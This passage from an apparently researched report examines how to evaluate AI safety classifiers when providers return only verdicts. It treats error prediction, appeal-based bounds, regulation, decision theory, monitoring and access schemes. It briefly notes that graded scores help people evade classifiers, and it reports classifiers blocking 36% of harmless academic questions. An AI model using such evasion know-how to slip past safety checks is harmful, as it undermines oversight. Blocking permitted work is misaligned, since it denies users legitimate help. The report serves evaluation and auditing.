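- language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task
- a small neural network that received an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing the prompt's meaning
- the same network with a coarse, noisy version of the embedding, for settings where even a machine may not read the prompt

The table gives the best result of each kind, as the average gain in percentage points over trusting every verdict.

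| Guard | Accuracy of the guard | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embedding | Noisy embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +1.2 | +3.1 |

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For Granite Guardian, the best version of GPT-5.4 beat the baseline on 11 of the 13 datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the highest average gain did so on only six. An operator can't tell in advance whether live traffic will resemble the datasets where the method helps.

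Much of the gain seems to have come from GPT-5.4's own ability to recognize harmful prompts, and less from knowledge of each guard's weaknesses. Predicting that a "pass" is wrong is the same as predicting that the prompt is harmful, so a model that predicts whether a guard's verdicts are correct is itself a guard. Reversing every verdict it predicts is wrong would produce a combined guard as accurate as its predictions. GPT-5.4's predictions were between 79% and 84% accurate for all three guards, although the guards' own accuracies ranged from 58% to 69%. An operator who is allowed to send live prompts to such a model could use it as a second guard.

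Adding up the predictions does not give a reliable error rate. The models that returned probabilities had calibration errors of at least 0.206, so their average confidence was typically off by 20 percentage points or more. That comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because the service did not return token probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for ranking verdicts but less useful for estimating a guard's overall accuracy.

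Ranking the verdicts worked better. The researchers could keep the 24% to 36% of verdicts that the best second model for each guard ranked as most reliable, with an error rate of at most 10% among them. The rest could go to a stronger classifier. With the noisy embedding, the share was 14% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and below 2% for the other two guards. However, the researchers used the test labels to find the cutoff at which the error rate reached 10%. An operator without labels could rank the verdicts but would not know where to set that cutoff.

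### A floor from successful appeals

Platforms that remove posts often let users appeal. The people who appeal are not a random sample, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, argue that appeals can still set a lower limit on the number of wrong removals. When a platform restores a post after reviewing the same evidence under the same policy, it concedes that the removal was wrong by its own standard. The number of wrong removals is therefore at least the number of such reversals, regardless of who appeals.

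In one illustration, a platform removes one million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. If it had promised in advance that at most 3% of removals would be wrong, it would have broken that promise. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes or gestures of goodwill, but the conclusion would hold unless these made up more than 36.2% of reversals, leaving fewer than 30,000 genuine errors. Because the count of reversals can only rise, the breach would show once about 64% of the eventual reversals had arrived, without waiting for every appeal.

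The paper is purely theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, did not test the method on any platform's records. They expect bad record-keeping to be the most likely cause of an apparent breach. For example, a table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with mass restorations after a software fault, or include posts removed in an earlier period. The method also fails if reviewers apply a more lenient standard on appeal or see new evidence.

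A result below the limit doesn't establish how good a classifier is. At a prevalence of 1%, the example guard flags 585 of every 10,000 prompts, and 495 of those flags are wrong. If a tenth of the wrongly blocked users appeal successfully, the reversals show that at least 8.5% of flags are wrong, while the true share is 85%. They also show that the FPR is at least 0.5%, since there can't be more than 10,000 harmless prompts, while the true FPR is 5%. A platform could reduce both lower bounds by rejecting more appeals. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't show that errors exceed a 3% budget, and Agarwal and colleagues would report such a case as uninformative.

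User reports work the same way for missed content. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a report, under the same policy and on the same evidence, it has conceded a miss. With one million removals and 140,000 conceded misses, the TPR is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. The one million must include every removal of harmful content in the category, by any route, or the calculated ceiling will be too low.

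Agarwal and colleagues show that checking appeals against an audit tests the audit rather than the moderation. In this check, staff review a random sample of removals, and the platform raises an alarm if reversals on appeal exceed the audit's upper confidence limit for wrong removals. Genuine reversals can't exceed the true number of wrong removals, so they can exceed the limit only if it is below that number. A 97.5% upper limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the limit rises too and the alarm isn't triggered.

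### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy indicators for each official EU language. A 2024 regulation that standardizes the reports specifies accuracy, precision and recall (another name for the TPR) for automatically removed content, and requires platforms to explain how they calculated these figures.

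Neither text defines what counts as accurate. Agarwal and colleagues describe three readings that the rules allow. A platform could estimate precision by having staff review a random sample of removals, report the share of decisions that users did not overturn, or describe accuracy only in words. A figure based on complaints takes almost no work to produce, but it improves whenever fewer people complain or the platform rejects more complaints. Appeals can't be used to check this figure because it comes from the same records.

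An outside evaluator also needs more than precision and recall to compare classifiers. Precision changes with prevalence, so the comparison requires the false positive rate. Calculating that rate from precision and recall requires the number of posts removed and the total number the tool screened. Measuring recall requires finding the harmful posts that stayed up, not just checking the removed ones.

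The law does not require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance. Without a target, the 47,000 reversals in the illustration would show that at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, but the platform would have broken no commitment. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget for each category of content before the reporting period begins. They acknowledge that platforms might respond by setting budgets so large that they would never exceed them.

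The records are large enough for such checks. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that, in the law's first two years, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Dispute bodies independent of the platforms overturned 52% of the decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These percentages cover only contested decisions, so they can't be read as error rates for moderation as a whole.

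## What the missing scores cost users and monitors

An operator who knows a guard's error rates exactly must still use the provider's threshold. The *cost of withholding* is the operator's expected loss at that threshold minus the lowest expected loss they could achieve if they saw the scores and set their own.

### Three users of the same guard

The table gives the expected loss per prompt for three users who differ only in the loss they assign to a miss. It assumes that 1% of prompts are harmful, that a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that the example guard (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05) fits the equal-variance normal model. A user who ignores the guard flags either everything or nothing, whichever has the lower expected loss.

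| Cost of a miss | Ignoring the guard | Using the verdict | Using the best threshold | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

In the second row, the user's expected loss with the verdict is 0.01 × 0.10 × 20 from misses plus 0.99 × 0.05 from false alarms, or 0.0695. With the scores, the user should flag a prompt whenever the odds that it is harmful are better than 1 to 20. The odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99, so the score has to be at least 99/20 = 4.95 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones.

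Measure scores in standard deviations from the harmless mean, so that the harmful mean is at d′ = 2.926. Under the normal model, a score of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as common among harmful prompts. This ratio equals 4.95 at

x = d′/2 + ln(4.95)/d′ = 1.463 + 0.547 = 2.010.

The provider's threshold is lower, at 1.645. Raising it to 2.010 cuts the FPR to 0.022 and the TPR to 0.82, and the expected cost becomes

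0.01 × 0.18 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.022 = 0.058.

For the user in the last row, acting on the verdict is worse than having no guard at all. A user free to ignore the verdicts would do so, and the missing scores would then add 0.027 to the loss instead of 0.032. The best threshold would more than halve this user's loss, even though it would catch only 67% of harmful prompts, because it would flag only 0.65% of harmless ones.

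That last figure depends heavily on the normal model, because it lies far from the operating point the evaluator observed. The best threshold would cost this user 0.015 if the harmful scores had twice the spread of the harmless ones, and 0.035 if they had half the spread.

The benefit of having the scores varies at least as much for real guards. Chegini and colleagues published enough figures for their fine-tuned guard on ToxicChat to repeat the calculation for a user with a miss cost of 5 and a prevalence of 1%. Ignoring the guard costs this user 0.050 per prompt. When the guard reasons before answering, following its verdicts costs 0.072, and using a threshold with an FPR of 1% costs 0.046. Without reasoning, a threshold with the same FPR costs 0.028. Access to the scores would therefore help this user very little when the guard reasons and a good deal when it doesn't.

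### Anyone with the score can recreate the verdict

An ideal decision-maker can do at least as well with the score as with the verdict alone, though the score may add little. Anyone who has the score can apply the provider's threshold to recover the verdict, and so can follow any policy that relies only on the verdict.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) generalizes this argument. An "experiment" is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state, such as whether a prompt is harmful. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for every set of actions and losses, it allows every combination of expected losses that the other allows. It is *sufficient* for the other if someone can reproduce the other's results from its own, using random draws but without knowing the state. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. When there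 are only two states, the converse also holds, so one experiment is at least as good as another for every user only if it is sufficient for the other.

A numerical example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, can be adapted to a guard. Suppose a guard rates 60% of harmful prompts high, 30% medium and 10% low, and rates 10% of harmless prompts high, 30% medium and 60% low. If high ratings become flags, low ratings become passes, and a coin toss decides each medium rating, the verdicts have a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25. No procedure, random or not, can recover the ratings from these verdicts.

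Whether users are worse off without the ratings depends on how bad each kind of error is for them. When harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best policy is wrong on 25% of prompts, whether the user has the ratings or only the verdicts. If a miss is instead four times as bad as a false alarm, a user with the ratings does best to flag everything above "low", for an average loss of 0.40, counting each false alarm as 1. A user with only the verdicts does best to flag everything, for an average loss of 0.50.

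*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that, for two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. A user with only verdicts can reach the operating point on the ROC plot. By ignoring some flags or adding others at random, the user can also reach any point on the straight lines from there to the corners at (0,0) and (1,1). Under the normal model, the example guard's curve is above those lines everywhere except at the operating point and the two corners, where it touches them. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for calibrated classifiers, two ROC curves cross exactly as often as the corresponding Murphy curves, which plot the loss for each cost ratio.

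*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) applies Blackwell's idea to calibrated weather forecasters. One forecaster is *at least as refined* as another if randomly altering the first's forecasts can produce still-calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as the second's. The least refined forecaster states the long-run frequency of rain every day, and the most refined always says 0 or 1 and is always right. For calibrated forecasters, this ordering is the same as Blackwell's.

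Their theory allows a fair comparison between a verdict and the score behind it. Someone who sees only the example guard's verdicts can make a calibrated forecast for each prompt by stating the share of harmful prompts among those that received the same verdict. With equal classes, this forecast has the Brier score of 0.069 calculated earlier. If the guard's own scores are calibrated and fit the normal model, their Brier score is 0.053. DeGroot and Fienberg also show that any strictly proper scoring rule splits into one part for calibration and one for refinement. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference of 0.016 is lost refinement.

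The ordering ranks a classifier's score above the yes-or-no verdict derived from it, but it does not rank every pair of classifiers. A good classifier's verdict can easily be more useful than a poor classifier's score.

### The weather forecasters' version

Meteorologists faced this choice long before guard models existed, because a weather service can announce "rain" or "a 30% chance of rain". They usually analyze it by considering a user who can pay C for protection, such as gritting a road, and who loses L if bad weather comes and the road is unprotected. If the probabilities are reliable, the user should pay for protection whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L. In the terms used here, a false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. The three users in the first table correspond to C/L ratios of about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.17.

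In 1977, Murphy compared the value of probability forecasts and yes-or-no forecasts across these ratios. If the probabilities are completely reliable, no user is better off with yes-or-no forecasts. If they are unreliable, yes-or-no forecasts, or even long-run averages, can be worth more to some users. In both real and invented examples, however, moderately unreliable probabilities were still worth more at most or all ratios.

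The European weather centre ECMWF reports a similar pattern for its own forecasts in *decisions decisions*, which measures value on a scale where relying on long-run averages scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts that yields probabilities, had greater value than its single high-resolution forecast at every ratio. The ensemble also uses many more model runs, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of stating probabilities.

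On the same scale, the example guard's verdicts are worth 0.85, 0.65 and −0.09 to the three users, and its scores are worth 0.86, 0.71 and 0.54. Hiding the scores hardly reduces the value for the user with a miss cost of 100, from 0.86 to 0.85. Murphy later made a much stronger claim than these numbers support. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a 1993 passage in which Murphy wrote that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

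### How much more data a monitor needs

Some people monitor a guard's output to detect changes over time, rather than to act on each prompt. A provider's update may shift the scores, or users may start writing riskier prompts. If the guard returns only verdicts, monitors can track the share of prompts flagged but not the average score.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that all of them rise by a small amount δ. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, the share flagged, p, rises by about φ(z) × δ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With n prompts, the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by φ(z)² converts it into the variance of an estimate of δ, which is p(1 − p)/(n × φ(z)²). The average score estimates δ with a variance of only 1/n. The *efficiency* of the verdict is the ratio of the two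 variances:

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)).

| Share flagged | Efficiency of the verdict | Verdicts needed to replace one score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 7% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 88 |

If a guard flags 1% of traffic, a monitor that sees only its verdicts needs about 14 times as much data as one that sees its scores. Detecting a shift in the scores of a tenth of a standard deviation, with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, takes about 785 scores or roughly 11,000 verdicts. Such a shift would raise the share flagged only from 1% to 1.3%.

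Psychologists incur the same loss when they split graded measurements into "high" and "low". In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) derived the same expression for the share of explained variance that remains after a researcher splits one of two correlated variables. A split at the mean keeps 64% of it, and a split one standard deviation away keeps 44%. In a study with a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 participants, a split at the mean cuts the chance of detecting the correlation from 78% to 57%, the same chance as with 50 participants and no split. Cohen estimated that splitting at the mean is generally equivalent to discarding about 38% of the sample, and splitting one standard deviation away to discarding about 55%. The calculation assumes normal distributions, and Cohen thought real data might lose somewhat less.

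Larger samples can make up for the lost information, but researchers may not collect enough. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) reports a comparison of 21,435 randomized medical trials, of which 66% had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials were larger on average than the trials with a numerical outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison shows how little information yes-or-no outcomes carry. It doesn't measure how much information researchers lost by splitting numerical outcomes into two categories, because some outcomes, such as death, are yes-or-no by nature.

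The efficiency formula applies when all scores shift together. When a change affects only a few prompts, verdicts can be a better signal than the average score. Suppose a new kind of attack makes up 0.5% of traffic and scores four standard deviations above the mean. The average score rises by only 0.02 standard deviations, but the share flagged rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Tracking the share flagged would reveal the attack with less than a fifth of the data required when tracking the average. A monitor with access to scores can track both measures, since the scores also give the share above any threshold.

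### Referring uncertain cases to people

Many operators want a third option besides blocking a prompt and letting it through. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as routers that block some cases, pass others and defer the rest to a person or a stronger model. Choosing which cases to defer requires some measure of confidence, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't provide.

Na measured how useful confidence is for ResponseGuard, the guard for text and images that returns a graded score. Its error rate over all cases was 17.2%. When the least confident half of cases was referred elsewhere, the error rate on the remaining half was 5.5%. The referred half must therefore have had an error rate of about 28.9% and contained 84% of all the mistakes. If reviewers decided every referred case correctly, the error rate over all cases would fall to about 2.8%. An operator who had only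 verdicts and referred a random half to the same reviewers would have an error rate of 8.6%.

Na credits the guard's good calibration for this result, but referring a fixed half of cases only requires the guard to be wrong more often when it is less confident. Calibration matters when the operator instead refers every verdict below a set confidence level, such as 90%. Pham and colleagues compared two versions of their own guard, trained with and without a penalty for miscalibration. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input, the version trained without the penalty kept 34% to 42% of cases and deferred the rest, while the calibrated version kept 73% to 78%. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it kept, but only because it kept so few.

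A team with a fixed reviewing budget faces a similar problem. The example guard flags 585 of 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful. The table compares how many harmful prompts the reviewers would find if they read flagged prompts before unflagged ones, in random order within each group, with how many they would find if they worked down from the highest score. The last column again assumes the normal model.

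| Prompts reviewed | Harmful prompts found with verdicts | Harmful prompts found with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 61 |
| 585 | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 94 |

The missing scores make no difference if the team can review exactly as many prompts as the guard flags, and they matter most when the team has time to review far fewer.

### When a verdict loses little

Users also lose little from missing scores when the provider's threshold suits the relative harm that misses and false alarms do them. Under the normal model at 1% prevalence, the example guard's threshold is best for a user if a miss is 58 times as harmful as a false alarm. For users with a ratio between about 27 and 127, the total harm from errors is at most 10% higher than with their best threshold. A provider that serves one kind of customer, and knows roughly how harmful each error is to them, can therefore withhold scores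 without doing those customers much harm.

The reasoning guard that Na tested gave almost all its scores as 0 or 1, so publishing them would barely help anyone set a different threshold or decide which cases to refer.

Badly calibrated scores can harm a user who treats them as accurate probabilities. Suppose the example guard's scores are calibrated for a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a customer uses them on traffic with 1% harmful prompts. If a miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, the right threshold for scores calibrated to this traffic would be 1/6. Applying that threshold to the guard's scores flags 18% of harmless prompts and costs 0.180 per prompt, more than three times as much as using the verdict alone. The right threshold for these scores is 0.952, which lowers the cost to 0.023.

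A customer who knows both prevalences can make this correction with simple arithmetic. Correcting other kinds of miscalibration requires labeled examples. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold for a poorly calibrated score amounts to recalibrating it, so a customer with enough labels can still benefit from the score. Blackwell's result also holds for poorly calibrated scores, because it assumes the user knows how often each score occurs among harmful and harmless inputs.

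Many customers will not know that, and a guard's calibration on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its calibration on unfamiliar ones. Pham and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had a calibration error of 4.5 percentage points on a standard set of prompts but 49.2 points on records of AI agents at work. Every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. They could not measure the calibration of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the services did not return the probabilities.

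Customers can also misjudge their own costs. Suppose one sets the threshold believing that a miss costs 5, when it really costs 60. With correctly calibrated scores, this customer incurs a cost of 0.204 per prompt, compared with 0.110 for following the verdict. Withholding the scores would prevent that mistake, but so would returning both the score and the verdict and recommending the verdict to anyone unsure of their costs.

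## Access to the scores of deployed safety classifiers

Some commercial guardrails expose only their decisions, and Faulkner and colleagues observed that this is common. Several large providers return more than that, so an evaluator should check what is available before estimating anything.

### What each service returns

| Classifier | What a customer receives | What a customer can change |
|---|---|---|
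| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories | Nothing, but customers can apply their own thresholds to the scores |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | A severity level for each category | The number of levels for text |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | A confidence band and the action taken | Filter strength: low, medium, high or none |
| Gemini filters on Google Cloud | A probability score, a severity score and a band for each | The threshold, and whether severity counts |
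| Gemini API for developers | An error code | The threshold: three levels or off |
| Open-weight guards | Everything, including token probabilities | Everything |
| Claude Fable 5's built-in classifiers (Anthropic) | A refusal with the name of the classifier, or a switch to another model | Nothing about the threshold |

OpenAI's service is free and returns more detail than the other hosted services. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and is flagged only for violence. With labeled examples, an evaluator can plot a full ROC curve for each category. The evaluator can also locate a category's threshold between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score. The overall flag has no single ROC curve, because it depends on several categories.

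Microsoft rates text from 0 to 7 and images at 0, 2, 4 or 6. According to Microsoft's technical specification *Content Safety Service*, customers get four levels for text unless they ask for eight. Four levels give up to three operating points, and eight give up to seven. The levels indicate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, not how likely the content is to be harmful. An evaluator can still draw a ROC curve after deciding what counts as harmful, but should not treat the levels as probabilities and compute a Brier score from them.

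Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service from AWS, sorts content into four confidence bands: none, low, medium and high. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains which bands each filter strength blocks, and *GuardrailContentFilter* lists the band among the fields in the service's reply. One run at the strictest setting, which blocks the low, medium and high bands, therefore gives the error rates for all three strengths if the setting does not affect the bands themselves.

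A "high" setting can be strict in one service and lenient in another. At AWS, "high" strength blocks the most content. In Model Armor, a separate Google service for screening prompts and answers, "high" flags only near-certain violations, according to Google's *Model Armor overview*. In Microsoft's Foundry product, "high" is a threshold that flags only the most severe content, but Microsoft calls it the "most restrictive setting". If an evaluation reports only "the high setting", readers can't tell whether the filter was strict or lenient.

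### Google's two routes to Gemini

Google Cloud customers can see how a filter scored one of Gemini's responses. Google's *Safety and content filters* states that the service rounds scores to one decimal, which would allow eleven possible values, but its sample replies contain values such as 0.95422274. An evaluator who cares about strict thresholds should check whether scores in live replies are rounded.

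Several settings affect what a test can measure:

- The filters are off by default for recent models, and the service then returns no scores.
- The default blocking method uses both probability and severity. The verdict then does not come from a threshold on one score, so the limits on the AUC do not apply. Choosing the method that uses probability alone fixes this.
- When a filter blocks a response, the service deletes the text. The evaluator sees a high score but cannot read the response to judge whether the block was right.

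A setting that returns scores without blocking anything would solve the last problem, but Google restricts who can use it.

The developer version of the Gemini API reveals less. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request fails with an error code. The general code, "safety", does not show which category was responsible or whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. To measure the hate speech filter, an evaluator should switch off the other adjustable filters and run the test at each of the three thresholds. Google's web interface for the same models does display the category and probability band of blocked content.

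### Open weights and a closing service

Anyone who runs an open-weight guard model can read the probability it assigns to "unsafe" and use it for more than plotting a ROC curve. Lek and colleagues gave guard models a prompt piece by piece and recorded the probability after each piece. Some models became highly confident as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, regardless of the rest of the prompt. Verdicts alone would have shown only where the probability crossed one half.

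Access to scores can also end. Researchers have widely used scores from Jigsaw's Perspective, one of the services in the 2025 audit of hate speech detectors, to measure toxic language. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or rerun old studies that used it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that depends on similar tools.

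### Classifiers built into frontier models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. A developer whose request triggers one receives a refusal. According to Anthropic's billing guide, refusals by the model itself look similar, but when a classifier blocks a request, an extra field names that classifier. In the consumer product, a blocked request goes by default to a less capable model. According to an Anthropic help page, that model is Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

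The help page also says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so a block can result from text the user never typed. The cleanest test uses the developer interface with the automatic switch off, sends only the test prompt, and counts classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Because the biology classifiers also check for harmful output, the same prompt might get different verdicts when the model answers it differently, so sending some prompts more than once is worthwhile.

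An outside test posted by seconds0 in June 2026 used only verdicts. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36% (exact 95% interval 27% to 45%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. The classifiers blocked all the high-school biology questions and 73% of the virology questions, but none in mathematics or philosophy, so the overall rate depends mostly on how many questions came from each subject. The test contained no harmful prompts, so it can't measure the TPR. seconds0 also cautions that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

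Anthropic initially hid even the verdict for one group of requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, the technical report published with the model, but did not notify users in the product when it applied. An evaluator counting refusals would have recorded every affected request as a pass. After protests, Anthropic made this safeguard visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

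### What developers publish about errors

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one number for each category of the moderation model, the area under the precision–recall curve. This curve plots the share of flags that are correct against the TPR as the threshold moves. The areas range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

These areas are hard to interpret because the document does not give the prevalence. A classifier that scores texts at random has an expected area about equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.637 would be impressive if 1% of the test texts were threatening and mediocre if half of them were. The document's results date from the model's release in September 2024. It contains no curve, thresholds or error rates, but customers can measure these on their own texts because the service returns scores.

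Anthropic has described its classifiers' errors mostly in words and diagrams. Its post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards says that they block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that Anthropic made this margin larger than for earlier models. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's.

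The safety margin makes it less clear which blocked prompts are false positives. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as requests to scan publicly accessible computer systems. Suppose a test contains 900 clearly benign prompts, of which the classifier blocks 45, and 100 low-risk dual-use prompts, of which it blocks 50. The FPR is 5% if the evaluator counts only the benign prompts as negatives and 9.5% if the evaluator counts both groups.

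Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. This figure is not an error rate. The same cut would reduce the example guard's 585 flags per 10,000 prompts at 1% prevalence to 88, and anywhere from none to all of those 88 could be false alarms. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the post gives no TPR from before or after the change, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from better ranking and how much from a more lenient boundary.

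Neither of Anthropic's two posts contains a ROC curve. Google's guide to Model Armor rates the risk of false positives at its three settings as "very low", "moderate" and "high", and advises customers to measure their own baseline.

### Reasons for withholding scores

Providers have several reasons to keep scores private, and each justifies less secrecy than it might seem to.

A competitor could train a copy of the classifier on its outputs. Scores make this easier, because a verdict carries at most one bit of information while a score with many digits can carry far more. But a competitor can also copy a classifier from its verdicts, though more slowly, and anyone can download a capable open-weight guard instead. OpenAI evidently considers the risk acceptable, since it returns 13 scores per input for free. The concern is more serious for a classifier trained on expensive expert data, but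 even then it doesn't justify keeping a ROC table private, because nobody could train a useful copy on a few dozen error rates.

Scores can also help people get harmful requests past the classifier. Security researchers have found that graded feedback generally makes classifiers easier to evade, although hiding it does not make them safe. This is the strongest argument for withholding scores from the public, especially where a single miss could help someone build a weapon. It is a much weaker argument for withholding them from a vetted evaluator who submits a fixed set of prompts and receives the results later.

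A more ordinary problem is that people misunderstand the scores. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence and does not claim that they are calibrated, but *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, calls them "calibrated". Hiding the scores prevents such mistakes. Publishing a calibration table would also prevent them, and it would help customers who want to correct the scores.

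Finally, a provider that publishes scores may find it harder to improve its model. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules based on scores may need recalibration. Updates also change verdicts, as Shire and Kim's tests of probes showed, so customers who see only verdicts face the same disruption and have less information to detect it. Google's approach is better for evaluators because it does not update the adjustable filters of a Gemini version after release, so the model version also identifies the filter.

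### Five forms of access

Full public scores and bare verdicts are not the only options. The table compares five others.

| Form of access | What an evaluator can calculate | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A published ROC table | Costs at every listed threshold, limits on the AUC and, if the thresholds are probabilities, a close estimate of the Brier score | No individual scores |
| Control over the threshold | The same measures on the evaluator's own prompts | One bit per query |
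| Scores rounded to bands | One operating point for each boundary between bands | At most two bits per prompt with four bands, or three with eight |
| A sealed test set scored by the provider | Any summary agreed beforehand, including the exact AUC and Brier score | Summaries to the evaluator, prompts to the provider |
| Full scores under confidentiality | Everything, including checks that nobody planned | All scores, but only to people bound by contract |

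A ROC table is the cheapest. It should state the FPR and the TPR at each threshold c. For scores meant as probabilities, a reader can then calculate the average charge at that threshold,

2c × (1 − π) × FPR + 2(1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR),

where π is the prevalence in the reader's own traffic. Averaging the charge over evenly spaced thresholds approximates the Brier score. Readers have to trust the provider's test set and labels, however, and the rates may not hold for their traffic.

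Letting an auditor set the classifier's threshold removes the need for that trust, and choosing thresholds at random gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. But this access can reveal more than the provider intends. An auditor who can test one prompt at many thresholds can find its score to within about 0.001 using ten well-chosen queries. Limiting the auditor to one query per prompt prevents this and still allows the Brier estimate.

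Bands are useful to ordinary customers as well as evaluators, since they let users choose a threshold and help reviewers decide what to read first. Because bands are coarse, their usefulness depends on where the boundaries lie.

With a sealed test set, the evaluator writes the prompts and keeps the labels secret. The provider scores the prompts and deposits the scores with a third party, who combines them with the labels and releases only the agreed summaries. Depositing the scores first stops the provider from adjusting them after seeing the labels. To check that the provider used the deployed classifier, the evaluator can send a random sample of the prompts through the public service. If all 300 sampled verdicts match those the provider recorded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of mismatches is about 1%.

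Summaries can leak scores if the test set is too small. With one harmful and one harmless prompt, the AUC reveals which scored higher. Someone who replaces one prompt and repeats the test could work out how the new prompt's score differs from the old one's. The third party can prevent this by requiring large test sets, using each set only once and rounding the results. In a set of 1,000 prompts, replacing one changes the Brier score by at most 0.001, and rounding to two decimal places almost always hides the change.

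The sealed test is probably the best compromise for a classifier that guards against severe misuse, because it gives exact measures without releasing any individual score. Its main weaknesses are that the provider sees the prompts and that unexpected results are hard to investigate. An auditor would need full access to examine, for instance, why the highest-scoring harmless prompts all concern vaccines.

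### What auditors can obtain today

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify AI developers' safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". This access would include model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures, not just check those the company selected. The same arrangements would suit the scores of deployed classifiers.

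The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies, and it requires more non-public information and less reliance on what companies say. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. By this standard, a ROC table that nobody outside the company has checked provides little assurance.

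They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about a guard would lapse when the guard has a new version or a changed threshold. The public would see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full version.

Today, access depends mostly on the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers who grant more access do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. These developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

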